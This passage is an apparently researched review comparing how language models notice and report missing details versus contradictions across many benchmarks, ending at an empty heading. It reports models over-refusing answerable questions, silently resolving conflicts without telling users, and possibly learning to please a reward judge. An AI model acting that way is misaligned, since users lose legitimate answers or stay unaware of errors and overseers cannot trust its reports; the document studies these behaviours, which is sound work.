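If models detect gaps and contradictions through the same mechanism, a problem with both should trigger it more readily than a problem with one. Results on the 34 such problems in Wu and Fard's set seem to show the reverse. ChatGPT asked questions about 6.3% of them, compared with 31.7% of the problems that were only incomplete. DeepSeek Coder asked questions about 12.9%, compared with 48.7%. One possible explanation is that a contradiction makes models less likely to detect a gap.

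These rates amount to only 2 replies out of 32 and 4 out of 31, but the drops are too large to attribute to chance. They may, however, reflect how the 34 problems were selected. Wu and Fard created a combined version only if it differed from both single-fault versions, and for most problems the deletion had already removed the part that would have conflicted. The remaining problems are those from which the engineer deleted less, or deleted something other than the examples. Models may have asked less about the gaps in these problems even before anyone added a contradiction. A fair comparison would use the incomplete versions of the same 34 problems, but the figures of 31.7% and 48.7% cover the whole set.

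Two faults can also hide each other. Wu and Fard show a version of the list function that is meant to be both ambiguous and inconsistent. The description says to increment "by a number" and the examples add 2, so they no longer conflict. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the number is 2. If the same thing happened when the engineers combined deletions with false examples, the models had less reason to ask about those problems than about problems with only one of the faults.

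*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later planted faults in descriptions of machine-learning methods and combined two known faults in 50 of them. It found no evidence that combining faults made them harder to locate. However, the models could give more responses in one condition than in the other, and the pairs weren't specifically a gap plus a contradiction, so it remains unclear whether one kind of fault masks the other.

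### In arithmetic, contradictions are usually harder to reject

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VC Search*, built a larger collection called PMC ("Problems with Missing and Contradictory conditions") from four sets of school mathematics questions. It has 2,914 incomplete and 2,113 contradictory problems. A language model either replaced a number with a vague word or added a condition that conflicts with the rest, and two other models checked that no valid solution remained.

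In one of the original problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the incomplete version, she eats "some" of the eggs instead of three. In the contradictory version, she also gives ten eggs to a neighbour, though she has only nine left.

Tian and colleagues warned the models that some problems might be faulty and measured how many faulty problems each model rejected. The table gives the averages over the four source sets, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step.

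| Model | Gaps, plain | Contradictions, plain | Gaps, step by step | Contradictions, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 23.2% | 30.0% | 49.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 57.1% | 28.9% | 67.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.2% | 25.9% | 72.3% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 3.8% | 10.6% | 40.8% | 24.0% |

Models rejected more contradictions than gaps in only 4 of the 20 combinations of five methods and four models that Tian and colleagues tried, so their claim that every method did worse on contradictions is nearly true. Two of the exceptions are in the table, under the plain prompt. DeepSeek Coder often filled in missing numbers with a preset value such as 0. This default repair kept it from pointing out gaps, much as default repairs kept the models in Wu and Fard's study from pointing out contradictions.

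The three Qwen models are more informative because they differ mainly in size. With the plain prompt, the largest model rejected problems with missing information more than three times as often as the smallest, while the rejection rate for contradictory problems stayed between 26% and 30% across all three. If larger models were just more likely to reject any problem, both rates should have risen. This is the best sign in these four studies that the two skills can develop separately.

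This evidence is still weak. When the models reasoned step by step, the larger ones did better on both faults, by 23 points on gaps and 11 on contradictions. The rates also don't show how often each model rejected problems without faults. The smallest model's rates of 23% and 30% are low and close together, so it may have rejected about a quarter of all problems, faulty or not. The plain-prompt results also don't establish a double dissociation, in which the smallest model is better at contradictions and the largest is better at gaps, because each of the two led on contradictions in two of the four source sets.

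### A solver can miss a contradiction too

Some of Tian and colleagues' results help explain why contradictions are hard to catch in arithmetic. In one method, the model translates the problem into formal constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether constraints can all hold at once. This check is close to the definition of a contradiction as a request that nothing satisfies. One would expect a solver to be very good at finding contradictions, since it never skips a comparison between two statements.

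This method caught only 5–15% of the contradictions, compared with 21–62% of the gaps. The solver can check only what the model has written down. In the duck problem, 16 eggs minus 3, 4 and 10 leaves −1, which at $2 an egg gives a mathematically valid income of −$2. The contradiction appears only if someone adds the rule that Janet can't sell a negative number of eggs, which the problem never states.

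VCSearch, Tian and colleagues' own method, tries to supply such rules. For each variable in turn, the model looks for wrong or missing constraints, using ordinary knowledge such as the fact that quantities can't be negative. The solver then runs again, and the model chooses between the old set of constraints and the new one. With this method, the models rejected 39–63% of the problems with contradictions and 62–93% of those with gaps. DeepSeek Coder rejected 53.6% of the problems with contradictions, up from 5.0% with the simpler solver method.

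The duck problem and the impossible garden both require knowledge that isn't in the text. This weakens the argument that only gaps require knowledge of the task and that the two faults therefore call for different capabilities. A model that knows how eggs and gardens work is better able to notice both a missing number and an impossible one. Contradictions stated in the text, such as two different prices for the same fence, are a better test of the ability to compare statements without outside knowledge.

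The solver experiments also show that a method can reject most faulty problems simply by rejecting most problems. VCSearch normally starts from a rough draft of the whole problem. Without that draft, the 7B Qwen model rejected 90% of the faulty problems but solved only 23% of the clean ones. With the draft, it rejected 75% and solved 78%.

### "Missing" as a catch-all answer

Rejecting a problem doesn't show that a model knows what is wrong with it. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) required models to give the reason. They took 100 questions that leading models could all answer from a supplied Wikipedia passage and altered the question or passage to create 1,600 test cases. The alterations introduced six kinds of fault, including missing information, contradictions, ambiguity and false premises, each at three strengths. The model should still answer if the fault is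 mild, and otherwise refuse and pick the right kind of fault from a list.

Missing information was the easiest fault to name, with accuracy ranging from 76% to 98% depending on the model. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on it and less than 52% on each of the other five faults, including contradictions, so the advantage for missing information appears very large.

Much of the gap between models' scores on missing information and on contradictions may come from how they use the labels. Muhamed and colleagues found that models use "missing" as a catch-all, giving it in 25% of their answers although it was the right label for no more than a sixth of the cases. GPT-4o also refused 63% of the questions it should have answered. A model that refused every question and always gave "missing" as the reason would score 100% on missing information and 0% on contradictions without understanding either. The instructions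 didn't encourage models to overuse "missing". When several labels fit, models had to choose the one that came first in a fixed order, and "missing" came last, two places below "contradictory".

Models also mislabelled some cases of nearly every other kind of fault as "missing". Muhamed and colleagues highlight two kinds for which this was frequent, ambiguity and information at the wrong level of detail (such as a question about average salary when the passage gives only two of fifty salaries). Calling a contradiction "missing information" also has some justification. If a passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, the reader lacks the correct figure. The mistake matters more in conversation, because a user who is told only that the revenue is missing may not realise that the passage contains an error.

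The same study measures separately whether a model refuses when it should and whether it gives the right reason. GPT-4o rarely answered a question it should have refused, but gave the right reason for only 54% of its correct refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both. Both skills apply to gaps and to contradictions, so two models could be equally good at detecting that something is wrong and still get very different scores for each fault.

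Larbi and colleagues also gave their models 300 clean coding problems mixed with 300 damaged ones, and asked each model which were unclear and in what way. All the models except the DeepSeek ones were best at labelling contradictions, followed by incomplete descriptions and then ambiguous ones. Contradictions also did the most harm to these models' code. None of the models was especially accurate, and the best score for naming the fault was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked to explain what was wrong, the models nearly always gave unclear or irrelevant explanations. A model may have picked the right label without finding the statements that clash, because contradictory descriptions written by GPT-4 tend to look odd.

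### What makes one fault harder than the other

| Study | What the model had to do | Harder fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Fard | Ask a question | Contradictions for three models, gaps for CodeQwen, no difference for CodeLlama |
| Wu and Fard | Pass the original tests | Gaps |
| Larbi and colleagues | Pass the original tests | Contradictions |
| Larbi and colleagues | Label the fault | Gaps, except for the DeepSeek models |
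| Tian and colleagues | Reject the problem | Contradictions, with some exceptions |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Refuse and name the fault | Contradictions |

In both coding studies, which fault is harder depends on how success is measured. ChatGPT did badly at asking about Wu and Fard's contradictions but fairly well at writing the intended program despite them. Calling either result its "ability to handle contradictions" would be misleading. For a developer who wants users to find out about their mistakes, the more useful measure is whether the model asks, because a model can do well on the other by fixing the mistakes without telling the user.

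Whether a faulty request has a default repair explains the sharpest disagreement, which is between the two coding studies, and predicts when a model will continue without asking. If the text offers a plausible way to carry on, such as a correct description beside a false example, models usually take it. They can also fill gaps without asking, as DeepSeek Coder did when it set missing numbers to 0. In these cases, a low asking rate reflects how easy the fault was to work around.

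Within each type, it also matters how visible the fault is. When Wu and Fard deleted half the words of a description at random, ChatGPT asked questions only about 5% of the time, and when they deleted 90%, it asked 54% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that models located a gap much more easily when a whole component of a method was absent than when one operation was missing from an otherwise full description. In one case, the description of a neural network left out a single step between two calculations, a gap that doesn't stop the work, and GPT-5.6-Sol judged it ready to implement.

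Visibility also affects how well researchers can build the tests. In *RefusalBench*, models wrote the altered questions and other models checked them. The checkers approved 97% of the attempted contradictions and 93% of the attempted gaps. When each question came with ten passages, they approved 90% and 73%, perhaps because a fact deleted from one passage can survive in another. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the cases that every checker approved, but a study with looser checks could easily include "gaps" that a careful reader can fill.

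The age of the models can't explain the disagreement between the coding studies, because studies on both sides tested DeepSeek Coder. But it does limit what we can conclude from the results about current assistants. The models Wu and Fard tested date from before mid-2024, and those Tian and colleagues tested had at most 7 billion parameters, which was small even then.

Newer models still often fail to identify a single planted fault. Ma and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on descriptions with exactly one unclear, missing or inconsistent detail. GPT-5.6-Sol did best overall, but identified the intended fault in only 20% of the descriptions with planted faults and 16% of those with faults that researchers had encountered in practice. The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for raising a different but reasonable concern. In a check on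 50 of the real faults, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 10% to 40% when it no longer also had to classify the fault correctly, but people still did substantially better. These scores combine all three kinds of fault, so they don't show whether newer models have more trouble with missing details or with contradictions.

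## Noticing a fault and telling the user about it

When a model starts work on a faulty request, it may have missed the fault, or it may have noticed the fault and not mentioned it. Most experiments so far can't distinguish between the two. Two studies come closer by giving a model the same request twice, once as a task to carry out and once with a question about whether anything is wrong with it. One study covers contradictions and the other mostly missing details, and four models were tested in both.

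### Models find most contradictions when asked but mention few

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 simple instructions, such as a request for an email or a travel plan. GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote further constraints that conflict with those. For example, one email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results. Adding one conflict at a time produced 864 conflicting instructions to compare with the 100 conflict-free ones.

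When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged an F1 score of 87.3%, second to DeepSeek-R1's 91.5%. F1 combines the share of real conflicts that a model detects with the share of its reported conflicts that are real, and it is low if either is low. A model that always answered yes would still score 67% on an even mix of conflicting and clean instructions.

Because He and colleagues reused the same 100 clean instructions throughout, it is also possible to calculate from the published scores how often each model made each kind of error. By this calculation, Sonnet 4.5 caught about 99% of the conflicts but also reported a conflict in 26 of the clean instructions. GPT-4o caught 85% and reported a conflict in 13 of the clean instructions. Some of Sonnet's reports on clean instructions may have been correct, since these instructions average 139 words and the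 annotators could have overlooked a real conflict.

The same models mentioned conflicts much less often when they received the instructions as ordinary tasks. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the requested text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, but only in 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it acknowledged the conflict and resolved it itself. Models were also more likely to obey a constraint that came later in the instruction, so they may resolve conflicts in favor of the later constraint by default.

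He et al. conclude that models recognize conflicts but fail to report them, which the results don't quite show. The yes-or-no question prompts a model to look for conflicts, and the model may never make the same comparison while writing an email. Similarly, people often read past a typo in a letter but find it at once when asked to proofread. The 85% therefore shows what GPT-4o can notice when told to look, and it may notice much less while working.

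### Conflicts between different kinds of constraint

Most of the stronger models were better at spotting a conflict between two constraints of the same kind, such as two limits on length, than between constraints of different kinds, such as a ban on the word "unforgettable" and a required opening of "Embark on an unforgettable journey". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one kind and 74.6% on conflicts across kinds. The newer Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.7% and 86.3%.

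Sonnet 4.5 appears to have caught more of the easier conflicts, those within a kind, than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but its F1 on them was lower because it also raised more false alarms. By the implied counts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 94% of conflicts within a kind and 67% across kinds, with 9 false alarms on the clean instructions. Sonnet 4.5 caught about 99% of both, with 26 false alarms.

In the threshold model from the start of this report, better detection means a wider separation, in standard deviations, between the signals for faulty and clean requests. For conflicts within a kind, the separation was about 2.9 for the older model and 2.8 for the newer one, so the newer model mainly had a lower threshold for answering yes. For conflicts across kinds, the separation rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so detection improved. Detecting contradictions is therefore not a uniform skill, since part of it can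 improve while the rest stays about the same.

He and colleagues also told four older models to check for conflicts before starting and to ask the user about any they found. On instructions with one conflict, GPT-4o asked 96% of the time, up from 1%. But it also questioned 40 of the 100 clean instructions, up from none. Its separation was about 2.0, slightly below the 2.2 implied by its yes-or-no answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's separation was 1.5, compared with 2.4 for its yes-or-no answers, possibly because the yes-or-no prompt had required an explanation before the verdict. Being told to check made all four models much more likely to object, but none became better at distinguishing conflicting requests from clean ones.

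### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

Models often have trouble identifying missing information, even when asking for it has no downside. QuestBench, by Li and colleagues, uses a multiple-choice format, so its results depend little on whether a model is willing to ask. Even the best models chose the right question no more than half the time on logic and planning problems. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn"), a few facts, and a question such as whether Alice is pleasant. From about 38 options on average, the model must pick the one fact that would settle the answer.

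Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question for only 37% of the incomplete ones, so poor reasoning about complete problems doesn't explain the logic results. For planning, counting only the problems it could solve when complete raised its accuracy from 47% to 54%. A likely reason for the gap in logic is that a model can solve a complete problem by working forward from the facts, while finding the missing fact means working backward from the question through every rule that bears on it. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems.

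Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let models answer "not sure". Recognizing that a problem was incomplete correlated only weakly with choosing the right question, at 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and just under 0.3 for school mathematics. Each data point was one model's record on a small group of related problems, so noise probably lowered these correlations. Even so, they suggest that noticing has two parts: seeing that something is missing and working out what it is.

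Newer models are much better at the easier part, noticing that information is missing, at least in one test. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and others on logic problems with several values missing. The models called only 0.6% of the incomplete problems complete. But when two values were missing and the models had to decide how many to choose, none picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of problems. They also underestimated the number of missing values about four times as often as they overestimated it. When they were given the missing values, they answered correctly.

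The 0.6% should be read with caution, because a model that reported a gap in every problem would have done even better. The models' visible reasoning is more informative: mentions of the specific missing values predicted whether a model would recover from a bad first question, but remarks that the problem was incomplete barely did.

Comparing scores for detecting contradictions with scores for detecting missing information is risky. In ConInstruct, a model gets full credit for saying that a conflict exists, even if it has found the wrong conflict or an imaginary one, whereas in QuestBench it has to identify the exact missing fact. This difference alone could make a model look far better at detecting contradictions.

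### When asked to look, models see ambiguity in clear questions too

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, ran a comparison that more closely matches ConInstruct's. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous questions are missing a detail in the sense used here. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

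GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when asked to judge them, but asked a clarifying question in 0.3% of cases when asked to answer them. Su and Cardie attribute the lack of clarifying questions to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. Their prompt also asked for an answer, which gave models another reason not to ask for details.

The difference is striking, but the 75.5% overstates how well GPT-4.1 recognises ambiguity. The model also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous, as well as 52.2% of the rewritten questions, in which annotators had supplied the missing detail. Its judgement carries some information, but much of its apparent awareness is a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

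Two older models show how misleading the raw rates can be. GPT-4o recognized 80% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4 only 15%, but GPT-4o also labelled 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, against 6% for GPT-4. In the threshold model, the separation is about 0.5 for both. They were about equally poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones and differed almost entirely in how readily they called a question ambiguous.

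With Wikipedia passages added to the prompt, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 36% of clear questions as ambiguous, down from 62%, but it also recognized fewer of the ambiguous questions, 62% instead of 80%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the presence of a passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether the passage supports several answers.

### Four models on both tests

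The table combines the two studies. The rates for conflicts when the model is asked are calculated from the published F1 scores, and the ambiguity rates are from the tests without Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Reports a conflict when asked (conflicting / clean) | Mentions one conflict unasked | Reports ambiguity when asked (ambiguous / clear) | Asks about ambiguity unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
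| GPT-4o | 85% / 13% | 2% | 80% / 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% / 28% | 0% | 60% / 49% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 9% | 18% | 55% / 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% / 14% | 4% | 69% / 62% | 4.9% |

All four models distinguished conflicting instructions from clean ones far better than they distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. The usual result in school arithmetic is the opposite, with models rejecting more problems that lack information than problems that contain contradictions. The difference may be due more to the tests than to the models. Annotators removed any conflict that was open to dispute, while the trivia questions are natural ones whose ambiguity is easy to miss. The studies may also have used different versions of the same models.

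GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught nearly the same share of conflicts when asked, but Claude mentioned them nine times as often without being asked. This is the best example in these studies of models that notice a fault about equally well but differ in how readily they mention it. It only partly supports the hypothesis of a shared skill and different tendencies to speak up. That hypothesis can explain why different models lead on different faults only if each model is readier to mention a different fault. Here Claude 3.5 Sonnet was readier than GPT-4o to mention both conflicts and ambiguity, which looks more like a general habit. However, the rates for ambiguity were so low that a fault-specific habit could easily have gone undetected. Haiku's 4.9% is not evidence that it noticed ambiguity, since it also asked about 5.4% of the clear questions.

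### Why an absence might be harder to notice

A mechanism suggested in *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) would make gaps harder to notice than contradictions. Most language models rely on attention, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions according to how well their "keys" match a query computed at that position. Attention can draw on both halves of a contradiction because both are in the text and have keys, but a deleted line leaves no key to match.

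Fu and colleagues gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an F1 score of 71%. For comparison, the researchers inserted stray lines into poems instead of deleting lines. Three models scored near 99.5% on finding these insertions, but only 30–74% on finding deletions from poems.

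The researchers then put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. The researchers take this as initial evidence that attention handles gaps poorly.

The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would look out of place even to someone who had never seen the original poem, so a better comparison would insert lines that fit.

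Comparing two documents is also a different task from judging what a request should contain. In AbsenceBench, the original contains everything that belongs in the copy, so a short program could find the deletions. When a user asks for the total cost of a fence but forgets to give the price per metre, the model has no complete request to compare against and has to work out from the task that the cost depends on that price.

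Fu and colleagues expect realistic gaps to be harder for this reason, but some may be easier. The word "cost" in the garden request points to the missing price, while nothing in the text points to the forgotten gate, so the attention explanation fits the gate better than the price. The explanation also fits poorly with Wu and Fard's study, where ChatGPT readily asked about gaps, although some of those gaps left visible traces in the text too.

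### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also avoid asking a model leading questions by looking for signs of noticing in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, on six open models. They trained each probe to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones using the activations just before the model's reply began. They measured how often a probe scored a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

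Within a single dataset, the probes averaged 0.94–0.98. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information scored 0.77–0.97 on another. Probes transferred between two sets of questions whose supporting passages lacked the answer scored 0.77–0.90. So probes can detect missing information from these models' internal states before the models write a word, whether or not they go on to mention it.

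Transfer between mathematics and passages was inconsistent, with scores at one choice of layer ranging from 0.17 to 0.94 depending on the model and dataset. A score far below 0.5 means that the probe ranked the questions backwards. The one-skill hypothesis requires contradictions to share a signal with missing information, but there is less reason to expect this if two kinds of missing information don't reliably share one. This is only weak evidence, because differences in the format of the text could also have affected the scores.

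A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) goes beyond probing by pushing a model's activations along a direction associated with unanswerable questions, which made the model decline to answer. However, the researchers chose the direction partly by how well such pushes worked, so it may encode a tendency to decline as much as recognition that information is missing.

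*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines phrases such as "square circle" that can't describe anything. Its main claim, stated in the title, would support treating contradictions and false premises as separate faults, but it leaves open how either relates to a missing detail. A short literature search found no study that compares a model's activations on two versions of the same request, one missing a detail and one containing a contradiction, though one may exist. Without that comparison, we can only guess whether the two faults share an internal signal.

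Kamiński and colleagues also used their probe to decide when a model should ask. In conversations where the user revealed a task piece by piece, 74–88% of the questions it triggered came while part of the task was still missing. Triggered questions improved on the model's ordinary behavior in only two of four models and made one worse. Even a perfect trigger would have raised the final success rate by at most 8 percentage points. The models were limited mostly by how they used the user's reply, so a model can notice a gap, ask about it, and still score low on the whole dialogue.

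### When silence counts as a lack of capability

Suppose two models notice contradictions equally well, but only one mentions them. The silent model is worse for a user, who may receive an email that breaks half the instructions. But a developer would fix it differently from a model that can't find contradictions. That model has to learn how to find them, while the silent one may need only an instruction or a different reward. It is reasonable to distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when told to, from its tendency, which is what it does unasked.

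By that standard, SciConvBench comes closer to measuring capability than ordinary use does, because it prompted every model to look for both gaps and contradictions. A lack of prompting therefore can't explain why different models did best on gaps and on contradictions, though different thresholds still could.

Capability and tendency are also hard to tell apart when a model notices faults unreliably. Suppose 5 in every 100 requests contain a conflict. Under the checking instruction, GPT-4o would catch nearly all 5 but also question about 38 of the 95 clean requests, or roughly eight needless questions for each useful one. Few users would tolerate that, and a developer might sensibly train the model to question requests less often. Its silence would then look like a tendency, but the cause would be poor discrimination. If a model discriminates well for one fault and badly for the other, the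 same training could lead it to report one but not the other, and a difference in what it notices would look like a difference in its willingness to report.

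## Training and prompting that change one skill or both

Training a model on only incomplete or only contradictory requests and then testing it on both gives stronger evidence than ranking different models, because only the training has changed. If training the model to ask for missing details also makes it better at handling contradictions, the two skills have something in common, though it may be only a habit of asking before answering.

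### Two copies of one model

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, came close to running this experiment. Their benchmark, AskBench, draws on math problems, medical exams, graduate-level science questions and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. A language model rewrote these into 400 questions with missing information and 400 with false claims.

The rewriter created gaps by removing or blurring details. One medical question about a child with a swollen abdomen lost the child's exact age, vital signs, diet and country of origin. To create a false claim, the rewriter kept all the original facts and added a confidently stated mistake. One question asks why metformin, a diabetes drug, rarely causes low blood sugar "given" that it works by stimulating insulin release, but metformin doesn't work that way. Every question has a hidden checklist of points to resolve. In a sample of 50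 questions of each kind, the checklists averaged 3.7 points for gaps and 2.3 for false claims.

The tested model has three turns and must answer by the last. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user, reveals only the details the tested model asks for, and scores the dialogue. The main measure is coverage, the share of dialogues in which the tested model resolved every point on the checklist before answering.

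Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a separate pool of questions. One copy practised on gaps and the other on false claims. Both learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the best-rewarded attempts more likely. The judge gave a reward at every turn. Suppose a user wants the cost of a fence but leaves out the price per metre and the width of the gate:

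- Answering straight away costs the model 2 points.
- Asking only about something that isn't on the checklist, such as the colour, costs 0.8.
- Asking for either the price or the gate width earns 0.8.
- Asking for both at once earns 1.
- On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 1, and another question costs 2.

For false claims, the model earns credit by identifying and correcting a claim instead of asking for a detail.

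This scheme doesn't penalize a long list of questions if at least one of them is on the checklist. All the training requests were faulty, so neither copy earned a reward for answering a clean request immediately.

### Each copy improved on both faults

| Model | Gaps: coverage | Gaps: correct answers | False claims: coverage | False claims: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 33.2% | 18.8% | 44.3% |
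| Copy trained on gaps | 67.9% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 62.8% |
| Copy trained on false claims | 80.7% | 61.7% | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| Untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 56.7% | 74.9% | 84.0% |

Training on missing information raised coverage of false claims by 45 points, nearly as much as it raised coverage of missing information. Training on false claims raised coverage of missing information by 59 points, more than training on missing information did. This pattern wouldn't occur if the two skills were entirely separate.

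In all four subject areas, the copy trained on false claims corrected more of them than the other copy but gave fewer correct answers. The question still contains the original facts, so a model can answer correctly through silent resolution, without mentioning the false claim.

The copies look more specialized under a stricter rule that gives them only two turns, the first purely for questions or corrections and the second for the answer. When information was missing, the copy trained on missing information answered 27.1% of questions correctly, against 19.7% for the other copy. On false claims, the copy trained on false claims led by 26.0% to 19.8%. Each lead is between two and three standard errors, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain both. But each copy was trained only once, and a second run might have produced different leads.

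Coverage under the strict rule gives a rough measure of how much training on one skill improved the other. Training on false claims raised coverage of gaps from 13% to 42%, about four-fifths of the improvement from training on gaps, which raised it to 50%. Training on gaps raised coverage of false claims from 20% to 51%, only about half of the improvement from training on false claims, which raised it to 78%. In the longer dialogues, the copy trained on false claims had led on gaps, but it lost that lead under the strict rule. The lead probably came from asking over more turns, not from being better at spotting what was missing.

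Results were more mixed on a second test of missing information, for which Zhao and colleagues converted QuestBench mathematics problems, each with one missing value, to the AskBench format. With three turns, the copy trained on missing information had higher coverage, 84% to 68%. Under the strict rule, the other copy was slightly ahead, 76% to 72%, but still gave fewer correct answers. The specialization is therefore modest and depends on the test, while both copies improved on the untrained model in every comparison.

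### How much of the improvement is a habit of asking

After training, both copies asked more needless questions, meaning questions asked after everything on the checklist was settled. On false claims, the share of dialogues with at least one needless question rose from 0.8% for the untrained model to 21.0% for the copy trained on gaps and 46.3% for the copy trained on false claims. Part of the rise occurred because the trained copies settled everything more often, which gave them more chances to ask a needless question. But among dialogues where the model had settled everything, the rate still rose from about 4% to 33% for the copy trained on gaps and 52% for the copy trained on false claims.

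AskBench contains no clean requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another set, IN3, to test whether the copies would answer a clear request directly. The untrained model always did. The copy trained on gaps did so 62.5% of the time and the copy trained on false claims 50% of the time. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the test seems to have been small. The published decimals fit 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, in which case direct answers would have fallen from 8 out of 8 to 5 for the copy trained on gaps and 4 for the copy trained on false claims.

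The copies also asked about more of the vague tasks, 16 and 17 compared with 11 before training. In the threshold model used earlier, the separation between vague and clear tasks was about 1.9 before training and 1.7 and 1.9 after it. These figures add half a case to each count because a perfect score has no finite value in the model. On these 25 tasks, a lower threshold for asking explains the whole change. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a real improvement in telling vague tasks from clear ones.

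A simple instruction also reproduces part of the effect. Prompting an untrained model to think like an expert and ask for any missing key information raised its coverage of gaps to 50.3%, more than half of the way from the untrained model's score to that of the copy trained on gaps. The prompt left coverage at 34% on mathematics but raised it from 15% to 56% on graduate-level science. Some of the gain from training was probably just a greater tendency to ask.

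The simulated user reveals only what the model asks for, so a habit of asking isn't enough to get full coverage. But a model can learn a standard list of questions, and the rewards encouraged such lists. It is reasonable to ask about age, vital signs, diet and travel history for almost any sick child, and a model could ask about all of them without noticing which ones this user had left out.

A standard list of questions won't correct a false claim about metformin, so the improvement on false claims after training on missing information is better evidence that more than a habit of asking transferred. That habit alone could still have raised coverage of false claims, though, because of how the judge may have scored them. AskBench counts a false claim as resolved once the model has corrected it, but under the judge's printed instructions, a point is resolved only if the user has supplied or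 confirmed it. If the judge sometimes followed those instructions literally, a model that asked "Did you mean metformin?" and got a yes would score higher than one that made the same correction in its answer.

### Reasons to doubt some of the scores

The trained copies also scored suspiciously well on ordinary, complete questions. After training on false claims, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 65% to 99% on the medical exam questions, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94%. On the graduate-level science questions it rose from 31% to 78%, above GPT-4.1's 70%. The training data included medical questions, which may explain some of the medical gain, but it's hard to see how a small model could learn that much science by practicing correcting false claims. On science questions with false claims added, the same copy scored only 32%.

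One possible cause is that the same judge gave the training rewards and the later scores, so the copies may have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by having two other judges rescore 50 dialogues on gaps. Each pair of judges agreed on at least 96% of the final answers. They agreed on only 60–80% of the intermediate decisions about which points the model had asked about, and those decisions are closer to what coverage measures. A further judge also preferred the copy trained on gaps to the untrained model. None of these checks covered the false-claim questions, so the evidence for transfer from gaps to false claims comes from a single judge.

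### False claims are not quite contradictions

AskBench tests false premises, which need not contradict anything else in the request. Correcting the claim about metformin, for example, takes some knowledge of pharmacology. Some of the false claims, such as a wrong step in a calculation, contradict other facts in the question, and a model could catch those by checking. Zhao and colleagues don't score these claims separately.

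A model can also correct a false claim without asking anything, but it can't fill in a missing detail that way. This made a large difference for untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered 12.4% of the questions with gaps and 74.9% of those with false claims. Under the strict rule, it answered on the first turn in 387 of the 400 false-claim dialogues, which broke the format, but the judge still gave it 73.5% coverage. Almost none of those answers counted as correct, because they came a turn too early.

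Gemini and the untrained Qwen model form a double dissociation: Qwen covered more gaps (21.4% to 12.4%), and Gemini corrected far more false claims (74.9% to 18.8%). But Gemini covered more gaps than Qwen (22% to 13%) under the strict rule, which reserved the first turn for questions, so Qwen's lead without the rule doesn't show that it is better at noticing missing details. Qwen led because Gemini tended to answer immediately, which greatly lowered Gemini's coverage of gaps but barely affected its correction of false claims.

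Gemini also often answered correctly without the missing details. It was right on 56.7% of the questions with gaps, and in at least 44% it was right without resolving every item on the checklist. Some of the questions are multiple choice, and some of the removed details weren't decisive. Zhao and colleagues found such cases in their own quality check. A low coverage score on gaps can therefore reflect a sensible judgement that the question can be answered as it stands.

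### Training on gaps and contradictions together

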